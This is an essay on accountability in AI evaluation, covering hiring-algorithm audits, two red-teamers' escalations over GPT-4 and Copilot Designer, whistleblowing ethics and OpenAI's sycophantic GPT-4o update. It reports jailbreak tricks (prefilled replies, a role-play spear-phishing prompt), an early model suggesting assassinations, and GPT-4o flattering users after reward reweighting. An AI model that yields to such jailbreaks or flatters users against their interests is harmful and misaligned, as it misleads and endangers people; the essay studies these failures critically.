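In its announcement of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". ORCAA had written "The assessments", in a report limited to one use of one type of assessment, so HireVue's insertion made the sentence sound much broader. In the next sentence, HireVue specified that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue used the word "representative"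 again in its blog post *Industry leadership*.

Anyone who wanted to compare the announcement with the report had to accept a legal agreement first. Engler (2021), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* that he could not quote the report because he had been forced to agree not to share it. He argued that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, which had not examined the products that had drawn criticism, including those that analysed faces or predicted employees' performance.

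HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterising the results. Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. Engler thought the report clearly showed that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination. The report records only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, so it is hard to tell who wanted the narrow scope. Even if ORCAA wanted it, HireVue had no good reason to describe the case as representative when its auditor had declined to.

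### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

Applicants who use pymetrics play twelve short games, and a model compares their play with that of an employer's most successful staff. The company claimed to release only models that met the four-fifths rule. Researchers at Northeastern University tested that claim in the summer of 2020.

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 in three instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the project's end, while the researchers had 60 days to deliver their final report. The money went to the university as a grant, not to the researchers personally. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues confirm in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that pymetrics paid in full before it saw the findings, so it could not withhold payment over a result it disliked.

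The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to review anything the researchers planned to publish. The company could ask them to remove proprietary information and to describe any repairs it had begun, but it could not otherwise edit the results or limit their circulation. If it shared the final report, it had to share all of it, unedited. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* describes how the researchers put the contract, the budget and the report online. They redacted one section, on how pymetrics trains its models, and left a note in its place saying the company had requested this.

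Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before release. The Northeastern contract suggests a less drastic solution, in which a client can have time to spot trade secrets and start repairs without getting a veto over the findings.

The researchers asked five questions:

| Question | Result |
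|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as pymetrics describes? | Yes, for two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender to score applicants? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying distorted data? | The researchers tried and failed |
| Could staff release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose? | The software would not stop them, but they must complete a checklist of over 100 questions and get a second reviewer's approval |
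| Does the method of filling in missing data distort the bias test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but this made no substantial difference |

To answer these questions, the auditors read the source code and examined the working files for seven completed models, including the full data for one. They did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. The work plan allowed them, for instance, to train the system on data only from white men to see whether it would produce a biased model. When they changed how missing data was filled in, the model they studied most closely still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so an employer who interviews only the top 10% of applicants can't rely on that result.

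The researchers said they were comfortable stating that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to the limits they listed. They had not tested whether pymetrics' games predict job performance, and had agreed in advance not to examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black men or Asian women. They also excluded models that pymetrics customised for particular employers. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, but Wilson and colleagues say these employees did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the fuller report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

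Engler suggests in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that money helps explain the difference between the two audits, because a consultancy depends on its clients while academics have other income. Two cases are too few to establish this, but a consultancy could still adopt Northeastern's terms on payment and publication.

### Why vendors want narrow audits

Vendors have good reasons to limit an audit. Wilson and colleagues argue that an auditor needs clear criteria in advance, and that their own audit could reach a result because pymetrics had already documented a specific practice for them to check. Two competent auditors asked only whether hiring software is "fair" might measure different things and disagree. Zuloaga made a similar point when she said ORCAA wanted a single case to make the discussion concrete.

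Few auditors have every skill a broader audit needs. The Northeastern researchers, who are computer scientists, said they were not qualified to judge the psychology behind the games. HireVue commissioned a different firm, Landers Workforce Science, to examine the psychology behind its own products. In April, HireVue (2021) announced that the firm had found no weaknesses that critically undermined HireVue's approach. Splitting the work this way can produce better answers than asking one auditor to cover everything.

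The law can also discourage a wider scope. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in studying combinations of race and gender, but American regulators did not recognise these combinations as separate groups. Someone might have sued the company if it had chosen a less accurate model to protect those groups. An auditor who insists on a wide scope may also lose the work, because some companies avoid audits altogether. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared discovering a problem their company could not fix, which would take away its "plausible deniability".

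These arguments justify limiting an audit to a narrow question, but not presenting the public with a broad conclusion. A narrow audit is honest if its readers can see how narrow it is. For example, BABL AI (2025) audited a hiring tool sold by Harver and offered an opinion only on the company's own assertions about its bias testing. The temptation to claim more is strong because vendors often commission audits to reassure people. Parker said HireVue wanted to ease concerns about its work, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

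### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Each year, a covered employer must have an independent auditor calculate selection ratios by gender, race and combinations of the two. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

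The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the software predicts job performance.

Employers also have great freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers software that replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for instance by producing a score that counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same product, give its scores different weight, and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit.

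In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents as if they were job seekers. The students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt or kept a completed audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

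Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. But not every employer had to publish, and those with bad results had a reason not to, because an audit that reveals discrimination could prompt lawsuits that cost far more than the city's penalties. Applicants therefore can't infer from the published results that hiring software in New York is generally fair.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors struggled to get data from software vendors because the law places duties only on employers. One said the guidance on selecting data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that produced excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed that half were men and half were women. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the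 "independent" auditor. The sample is small, but many auditors sell this service and so have little reason to exaggerate its faults.

City officials rarely caught such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a statement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the department had trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

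The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one compliance problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Investigators made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, and staff directed only three of them correctly.

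The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures, better handling of complaints and more reviews on its own initiative. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper advised employers that they might face stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would help with missing or faulty audits, but the law would still not set a minimum ratio or require anyone to test whether the software chooses good employees.

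### Refusing a scope that cannot support the claim

An auditor should refuse a scope that is too narrow to support the claim the client wants to make. The easiest way to check this is to ask the client, before signing, for the sentence it hopes to publish. The auditor can then list the facts that would make the sentence false and see whether the planned tests could reveal them.

Suppose HireVue had wanted to announce that its assessments were free of bias. The audit could not have supported that claim, because ORCAA's scope excluded custom assessments and a single biased one would make the claim false. ORCAA could have asked to examine a random sample of custom assessments, or proposed a narrower statement: "ORCAA reviewed our documents for one ready-made assessment and concluded that it meets the four-fifths rule." If HireVue had rejected both options, ORCAA should have turned down the work.

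If an auditor refuses a job because its scope is inadequate, the client may hire someone less strict. But the client is paying partly for the auditor's reputation, and a respected auditor who accepts an inadequate scope makes a misleading claim more persuasive.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the minimum scope of a bias audit, and auditors can't make an employer pay for more. They can still state the audit's limits on the first page, where applicants will see them: "These ratios do not show whether the software is lawful or whether it predicts job performance." They should also refuse to calculate ratios from data that the client has invented or selected to look good.

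### Correcting a client's public statement

Auditors remain responsible for how clients use their names. When a client misstates a result, people believe it because an independent expert appears to stand behind it, and they have no reason to doubt it if the expert stays silent. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that by turning ORCAA's analysis into marketing, HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

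ORCAA does not seem to have corrected HireVue's announcement when a correction would have mattered most. On the day of the announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed readers to a magazine article and HireVue's copy of the report without mentioning any error. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, later told VentureBeat that complaints about the release of the results reflected a lack of legal standards. He had a point, but ORCAA could have said, without a new law, that its client's announcement contradicted its report.

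ORCAA may have objected in private, or its contract may have barred it from speaking. It also had a commercial reason to avoid a dispute, since HireVue had announced that the two would keep working together.

An auditor in this position should write to the client at once, quote its public statement alongside the relevant passage of the report, and ask for a correction within a few working days. If the client refuses, the auditor should publish a correction, which can be as short as two sentences: "HireVue describes the case we audited as representative. Our report says that it is not necessarily representative of the company's business." This correction reveals no trade secrets and does not accuse the client of any motive.

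An auditor should publicly correct a client's exaggeration when it could change someone's decision. For example, an employer might buy a custom assessment in the mistaken belief that ORCAA has checked it. The auditor doesn't need to correct a client for calling an audit "rigorous" or itself an "industry leader", because readers can recognise this as advertising.

Auditors can use the contract to guard against misleading publicity by the client. Northeastern's agreement with pymetrics required each side to get written approval before using the other's name in publicity, except for basic facts about the project and an initial press release about its existence and purpose. Pymetrics would apparently have needed the university's consent to quote the results under the university's name. If it had published a misleading announcement anyway, the researchers could have responded with their own report.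 An auditor without such terms can at least tell the client in writing that its statement is false and decline further work until the client corrects it.

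## Two red-teamers who took findings past their first contact

In 2022 and 2023, two red-teamers decided that the people who received their reports would not do enough, and took their findings to others. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, went to a member of OpenAI's board. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who tested his employer's image generator on his own initiative, wrote to legislators, a federal regulator and Microsoft's board.

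Labenz thought the model he had tested was safe enough to release but feared what its successors might do. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw a product already on sale.

### Labenz and the early GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI gave some of its business customers a preview of the model that became GPT-4. One was Labenz's company, Waymark, which makes software for producing video ads. Labenz asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join, and it invited him into its red team. Labenz recalls in his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) that the team had about 30 members, that only half took much part, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. He dropped his other work and tested the model for 80 hours a week for two months. He had heard that other testers were paid $100 an hour, but he took no pay. Nearly everything known about the dispute that followed comes from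 Labenz, and OpenAI does not appear to have published its own version.

The first version Labenz tested was a helpful-only model, which OpenAI had trained to satisfy the user but not yet to refuse anything. When he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI assured him that it would not release the model in that state.

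Labenz was more worried by a later version, labelled "Safety". OpenAI had told testers to expect it to refuse all unsafe requests. It refused when he asked how to kill the most people possible, but when he asked again and added the first few words of a willing reply, the model continued the reply and answered the question. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that every simple trick of this kind worked. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not reproduce the failure, so he sent them screenshots.

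Labenz then asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing the model, and whether it had a plan for controlling more powerful ones. The staff running the programme said they could not discuss it. He told them that this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. As he remembers it, they neither forbade this nor suggested anyone he could talk to.

Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety, who had heard only rumours about the model, and told them what it could do. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board, and one of its members agreed to talk to him. She had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. He urged her to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were falling behind its models' abilities.

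Another red-teamer told OpenAI that Labenz was talking to outsiders, and the company removed Labenz from the programme during a video call. The board member wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally.

OpenAI had grounds for complaint. Labenz had described a secret model to people outside the company. He had also worked around an instruction not to run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by entering individual questions by hand. This gave OpenAI reasons to discuss his conduct instead of his findings. But talking to the board member was the most defensible thing he did, since the board's job was to oversee the company. By his account, she then relied on OpenAI's team to tell her whether he could be trusted, although his complaint was about that team's work. She could have asked for the screenshots and tried the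 prompts herself.

Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to wait.

### What OpenAI changed before the release

Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Labenz tried his old red-team prompts on the first day and found the safeguards much better than those of the "Safety" version, although other users soon found ways around them. He wrote to OpenAI to say so. He also warned that keeping red-teamers uninformed could radicalise some of them, and he says OpenAI told him it would do some things differently in future.

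OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares the version of GPT-4 launched in March 2023 with an early version trained to follow instructions. It confirms that the early version could give advice on planning attacks, and includes an example where someone asks how to kill the most people with one dollar. Before the launch, OpenAI trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice, used data from earlier models to make it harder to trick, and built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help detect misuse. The company called the result significantly safer but admitted that its safeguards were "brittle in some cases".

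The system card also describes a larger effort than the one Labenz saw. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, and the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that the testing lasted six months. Labenz was there for two, so he may have described those months accurately and still missed most of the work. It is unclear whether his approach to the board changed anything, because OpenAI may already have planned these improvements.

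At least one of the failures Labenz found persisted after the launch. He had written a prompt for spear phishing, a fraud in which an attacker wins a particular person's trust to extract information. In it, he told the model that it was a hacker and would go to jail if the victim caught on. He tried the prompt on each new version of GPT-4 and reported each time that it still worked. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, introduced in November 2023, finally refused that prompt but complied with a less blatant one.

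Labenz kept quiet about this for a year, partly to avoid advertising a criminal technique. He admits he also worried about his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. An unpaid tester can still have a commercial reason for silence. He told the story publicly on 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Labenz did not think his complaint caused the dismissal, and 80,000 Hours noted that almost everyone involved denied that the dismissal was about a specific safety dispute.

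### Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft's Copilot Designer produced images from written requests, using OpenAI's model DALL-E 3. Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested both in his own research. His letters, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), and a report by GeekWire, a technology news site, give this sequence:

| Date | What Jones did | Response |
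|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Told his managers and Microsoft's security incident system about a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards | The security team closed the case the same day and suggested that he tell OpenAI |
| 9 December | Reported the problem on OpenAI's website | No reply, according to Jones |
| 14 December | Published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 | His manager said Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it, and he did |
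| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to three members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Microsoft and OpenAI said his technique did not bypass their safeguards |
| 14 February | Called for Copilot Designer's temporary withdrawal on an internal forum, where the post drew over 70,000 views | Microsoft kept the product available |
| 6 March | Wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law | The FTC confirmed receipt, and Microsoft soon blocked several prompts |

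The evidence for Jones's two findings differs. The first was the technique for getting around the safeguards. Both companies said they had investigated it and found that it didn't work on their products. Jones stood by his report, but outsiders can't tell who is right without the details.

The second finding was that Copilot Designer added harmful content that nobody had requested. The prompt "car accident" alone produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. OpenAI had already disclosed in DALL-E 3's system card that harmless prompts could sometimes produce suggestive images, especially of women. Jones sent Microsoft's board a link to more than 200 images that he found concerning. The companies' denials in January did not address this finding.

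Microsoft said in January that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them before going public. Jones replied that he had used them, and quoted the message closing his case. Microsoft later added that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI. Jones also said he had sent several reports to an email address at Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI that reached five employees and issued no tracking numbers. According to Jones, a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward such reports to the team that could repair the product.

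Some of Jones's requests were easier to defend than others. In December he wanted OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3 everywhere. But he later told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Microsoft could therefore have fixed much of the trouble without a new model. When it refused to withdraw the product, Jones suggested warning users and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but he says Microsoft did neither. These steps would have taken little effort and would have told parents about the risk while the engineers worked on it.

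After the March letters, Microsoft thanked Jones for his effort in testing its technology. By 8 March it had blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis, according to The Decoder (2024). Copilot Designer also began refusing to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, but it still produced violent car crash scenes. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* described the changes as part of continuous monitoring. The timing suggests that the letters and the news coverage influenced the changes more than continuous monitoring did.

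Blocking those prompts stopped Jones's examples from working but may not have repaired the fault. A client will often block only the reported prompts if a report consists mainly of striking examples. An evaluator can make this harder by describing the general failure, such as "adds sexual content to unrelated requests", and testing the repair on prompts the client has not seen.

### De George's conditions

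The philosopher Richard De George proposed a test for engineers and other employees who are considering telling the public about a dangerous product. *DeGeorge's Conditions*, a university web page that quotes him, gives three conditions under which disclosure is morally permitted:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors about the concern.
3. If the immediate superiors did not resolve it, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

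Two more conditions make disclosure obligatory. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* summarises them:

4. The employee has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

De George gives the company a chance to repair the product first, and does not ask employees to ruin their careers for nothing. The third condition is hard to meet in a large company, where an employee might spend years going from one office to the next. TU Delft's version is more lenient, requiring only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and the employee's own safety.

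Labenz did not meet these conditions in October 2022, so going to the press would have been premature. He had told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's launch, the company had not released the model, and a board member had just promised to look into his concerns. His evidence also came from unfinished versions, so it could not show how the final one would behave.

The conditions cover public disclosure, but they also cast doubt on Labenz's decision to consult friends before the board. He could have asked his friends how to reach a board member without describing the model to them. The Ethics Centre points out that even a justified breach of a promise can leave "moral residue", an obligation to apologise or make amends. For Labenz, that could have meant telling OpenAI exactly whom he had consulted and what he had disclosed.

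Jones's LinkedIn letter fails De George's third condition because he published it 13 days after his first report and before he had written to Microsoft's board. By March he had a much stronger case. He had spent three months contacting managers, the responsible AI office and the product's leaders, and anyone could check his "car accident" example. But he wrote to the FTC on the same day as the board, which left the directors no time to act first. On TU Delft's more lenient reading, he had done enough by then. Whether he was obliged to go public depends on how serious the harm was, and people can reasonably disagree about how serious the harm from offensive images is.

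### Davis's alternative

The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this approach fits real whistleblowers badly because it has too many exceptions to stand as a rule. Whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking, many reveal wrongdoing too late to prevent any harm, and others speak in time but fail to stop it. Under De George's fifth condition, most of these people had no duty to speak. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and the famous cases.

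Davis bases the duty on complicity. People must disclose what they learned through their work for a legitimate organisation if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that it is committing a serious moral wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak. They don't have to show that speaking will prevent harm. CIO Wiki explains that, under this theory, the point of whistleblowing is mainly to avoid complicity.

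Davis would probably have agreed with De George that Labenz had no duty to go public in October 2022, because OpenAI did nothing wrong by testing an unfinished model. The two theories apply different tests to the spear-phishing prompt. By late 2023, as Labenz pointed out, people could get the same help from freely available models, so disclosure would have prevented little and De George's fifth condition was not met. Davis would ask what Labenz's work was being used for. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks Labenz by name among the red-teamers but adds that taking part does not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had also admitted that its safeguards were brittle, so Labenz's work was not supporting a false claim. If OpenAI had announced that it had fixed everything the red team found, Davis's theory would have given Labenz a strong reason to contradict it, even if doing so would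 not have prevented any crime.

The theories give the reverse result for Jones. De George's conditions may have obliged him to speak in March 2024. Davis might agree that Microsoft acted wrongly by promoting Copilot Designer to "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." when it knew about the images. But Jones tested the product on his own initiative, and his letters do not say that he helped to build or approve it. Davis's theory permits him to stay silent if his work contributed nothing to the product, though it would require an engineer who had certified the filters to speak.

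Davis's theory is more demanding for paid evaluators, because a client can use their work to reassure people. An evaluator whose report helps sell a product cannot excuse silence by saying a correction would probably change nothing.

### When the law overrides confidentiality

American law has required one profession to break confidentiality to protect other people. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily identify her as Tatiana Tarasoff, and asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

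In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens with violence. On confidentiality, the court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger or should have done so by the standards of the profession. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

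The psychologist's position resembles an evaluator's because he reported the danger and a superior then told him to drop the matter. Under the court's decision, neither the superior's order nor the promise of confidentiality settled what was owed to Tarasoff.

But Poddar had threatened one identifiable woman, and a telephone call might have saved her. A red-teamer who finds that a chatbot helps with poisons doesn't know who will ask for that help, or whether anyone will, so there is nobody in particular to warn. A public warning could teach poisoners what to ask. The court also relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and on professional standards for judging whether a patient is dangerous. AI evaluators have no such settled standards. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, so courts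 would have to extend the rule a long way to cover most AI findings.

The analogy is closest when an evaluator reads real users' conversations. If a chatbot has encouraged a man to attack his former wife, and he has named her, the evaluator should make sure that someone contacts the police that day, even if the contract forbids sharing client data.

### What protection Labenz and Jones would have now

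Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who choose to report rather than requiring them to. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees of companies that train the largest models, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside contractors.

SB 53 can protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but the danger has to be a catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Employees can report the risk to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The statute does not protect them if they go to the press.

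The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people, including self-employed workers, volunteers and contractors' staff. Since August 2026, it has also applied to reports of AI Act infringements. Its weakness is that it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, not reports of lawful dangers. The boundary is not always sharp. The directive treats conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An evaluator who reasonably suspects that a developer has neglected this duty could be protected.

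In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It would suit evaluators best of the three, but it is only a proposal.

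The table applies the three texts to both men, supposing for the EU's rules that they had worked in Europe:

| | Outside contractors covered? | Does a lawful danger count? | Labenz | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only if catastrophic | No protection, since he was not an employee | Probably none, since the images posed no catastrophic risk |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Yes, and volunteers too | Generally not | Possible, if he reasonably suspected an infringement | Possible, if he reasonably suspected a breach of AI or consumer law |
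| Proposed US Act | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | Uncertain, since an unpaid tester may not be a contractor | Arguable for his letters to the FTC and Congress |

None of these laws would clearly have protected Labenz when he described GPT-4 to his friends. The EU directive could have helped him after OpenAI removed him, because it counts the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. But a court would first have to accept that his unpaid access was such a contract.

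### An order of escalation

Both men had to decide where to take their findings next during the dispute, and both made mistakes that a plan could have prevented. An evaluator should agree with the client on the steps, and a deadline for each, before testing begins. For a serious finding in a product already on sale, two working days per internal step would often be reasonable. The order below keeps the finding confidential for as long as the client has a real chance to act on it.

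1. **Named contact.** Send the full finding, including the prompts and the failure rate, and ask for a specific repair by a specific date. If that person leaves or loses their job, as happened in 2026 when OpenAI dismissed staff who dealt with outside evaluators, turn to the backup contact. If the contact cannot reproduce the failure, offer to demonstrate it live.

2. **Senior management.** Write to the person who can delay or withdraw the product, and copy in the first contact so that nobody can call the message an indiscretion. One page is enough if it says what could happen to users, what the evaluator has already reported, and what decision is needed. Include a cheaper temporary measure, as Jones did when he suggested a warning and a new age rating.

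3. **Board.** Write to the whole board or the responsible committee, because a single director may simply ask the criticised team for its opinion. Attach evidence that the directors can check without that team's help. The evaluator should also ask for a written decision, even if the decision is to accept the risk.

4. **Regulator.** Get legal advice, then choose an authority that has power over this kind of harm. The professional codes speak only of "appropriate" authorities, so the evaluator should identify one before signing the contract and reserve the right to contact it. The report should contain what the authority needs to investigate, without unrelated trade secrets or customers' data.

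5. **Public.** Go public if the danger is serious, the evidence is strong, the earlier steps have failed, and people could protect themselves if they knew. Tell them what the product does and how to avoid the harm, but leave out instructions for causing it. Jones could have warned parents about Copilot Designer without explaining how to get around its safeguards.

An evaluator can skip steps when waiting would put someone in immediate danger, or when the people at the next step are hiding the problem. A slow reply from the company is not enough by itself. An evaluator who has waited two days for an answer about offensive images should write to senior management. An evaluator who finds a live chatbot coaching a suicidal teenager should call whoever can switch it off and, if the teenager can be identified, the emergency services.

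## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and failures caused by helpfulness

Some of the people who tested an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 had only a sense that its behaviour was slightly off, which was much less evidence than the more than 200 images Shane Jones could send Microsoft's directors. Users in a trial liked the update, and OpenAI released it. Three days later, the company could see that something was wrong and began to withdraw the update. The model had been flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive decisions.

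ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, had 500 million users a week at the time. The testers worked for OpenAI but, like outside evaluators, could only advise on the release.

GPT-4o's fault was sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Two other failures come from helpfulness. In harmful compliance, a system does what the user asks even though the result is dangerous. In overreach, an AI agent exceeds its authority to finish its task. A client may be slow to see any of these as a fault because the system appears to be doing its job well.

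### How flattery earned a higher score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

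The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to help GPT-4o make better use of user feedback, fresher data and what ChatGPT remembers about each user. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

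An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business idea, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply:

| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Total if weighted 80/20 | Total if weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The candid reply scores higher when the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering one overtakes it once that share drops below two-thirds. Over many such comparisons, training would produce a model that flatters users, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

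In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed the problem on having relied too much on short-term feedback. A user can press the thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer but may need months to learn whether the advice was good.

### What OpenAI's tests could detect

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flatters well-meaning people could pass them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

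OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. Finally, the company's in-house experts spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". None explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

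OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had trained the GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B test used the same kind of rating to judge the result. Both a sycophantic model and a good one would score well on that measure, so the favourable trial was hardly any evidence that the model was not sycophantic. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was the only evidence OpenAI had that pointed to the fault.

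The testers' unease would have justified a further test, and OpenAI's account mentions no reason why the update couldn't wait a few days. But a company need not cancel a release whenever a tester feels uneasy. If somebody feels uneasy before every release, the feeling carries little information, and OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts, how strongly they put them, or how often testers have felt the same way about an update that turned out to be harmless.

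### Turning unease into a finding

A tester who thinks a model has become too agreeable can check this quickly by writing 20 messages to which a sensible friend would object, for instance from someone who wants to spend their savings on a weak business idea. Sending each message five times to both the old and new versions produces 100 answers from each. The tester can then report a finding, such as "the new version endorsed the plan in 61 of 100 answers and the old version in 22", rather than an impression that the model "feels off".

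If there is no time for this, the tester should report the concern anyway, since the ACM code does not require proof. The tester must be honest about how little they know: "I think the new version agrees with users too readily. I have not measured this but could do so in two days, and I advise against releasing the new version before then." This wording makes it clear that the concern is not about style, though a manager can still reject the advice.

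### The withdrawal and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and other faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to do so on the basis of testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

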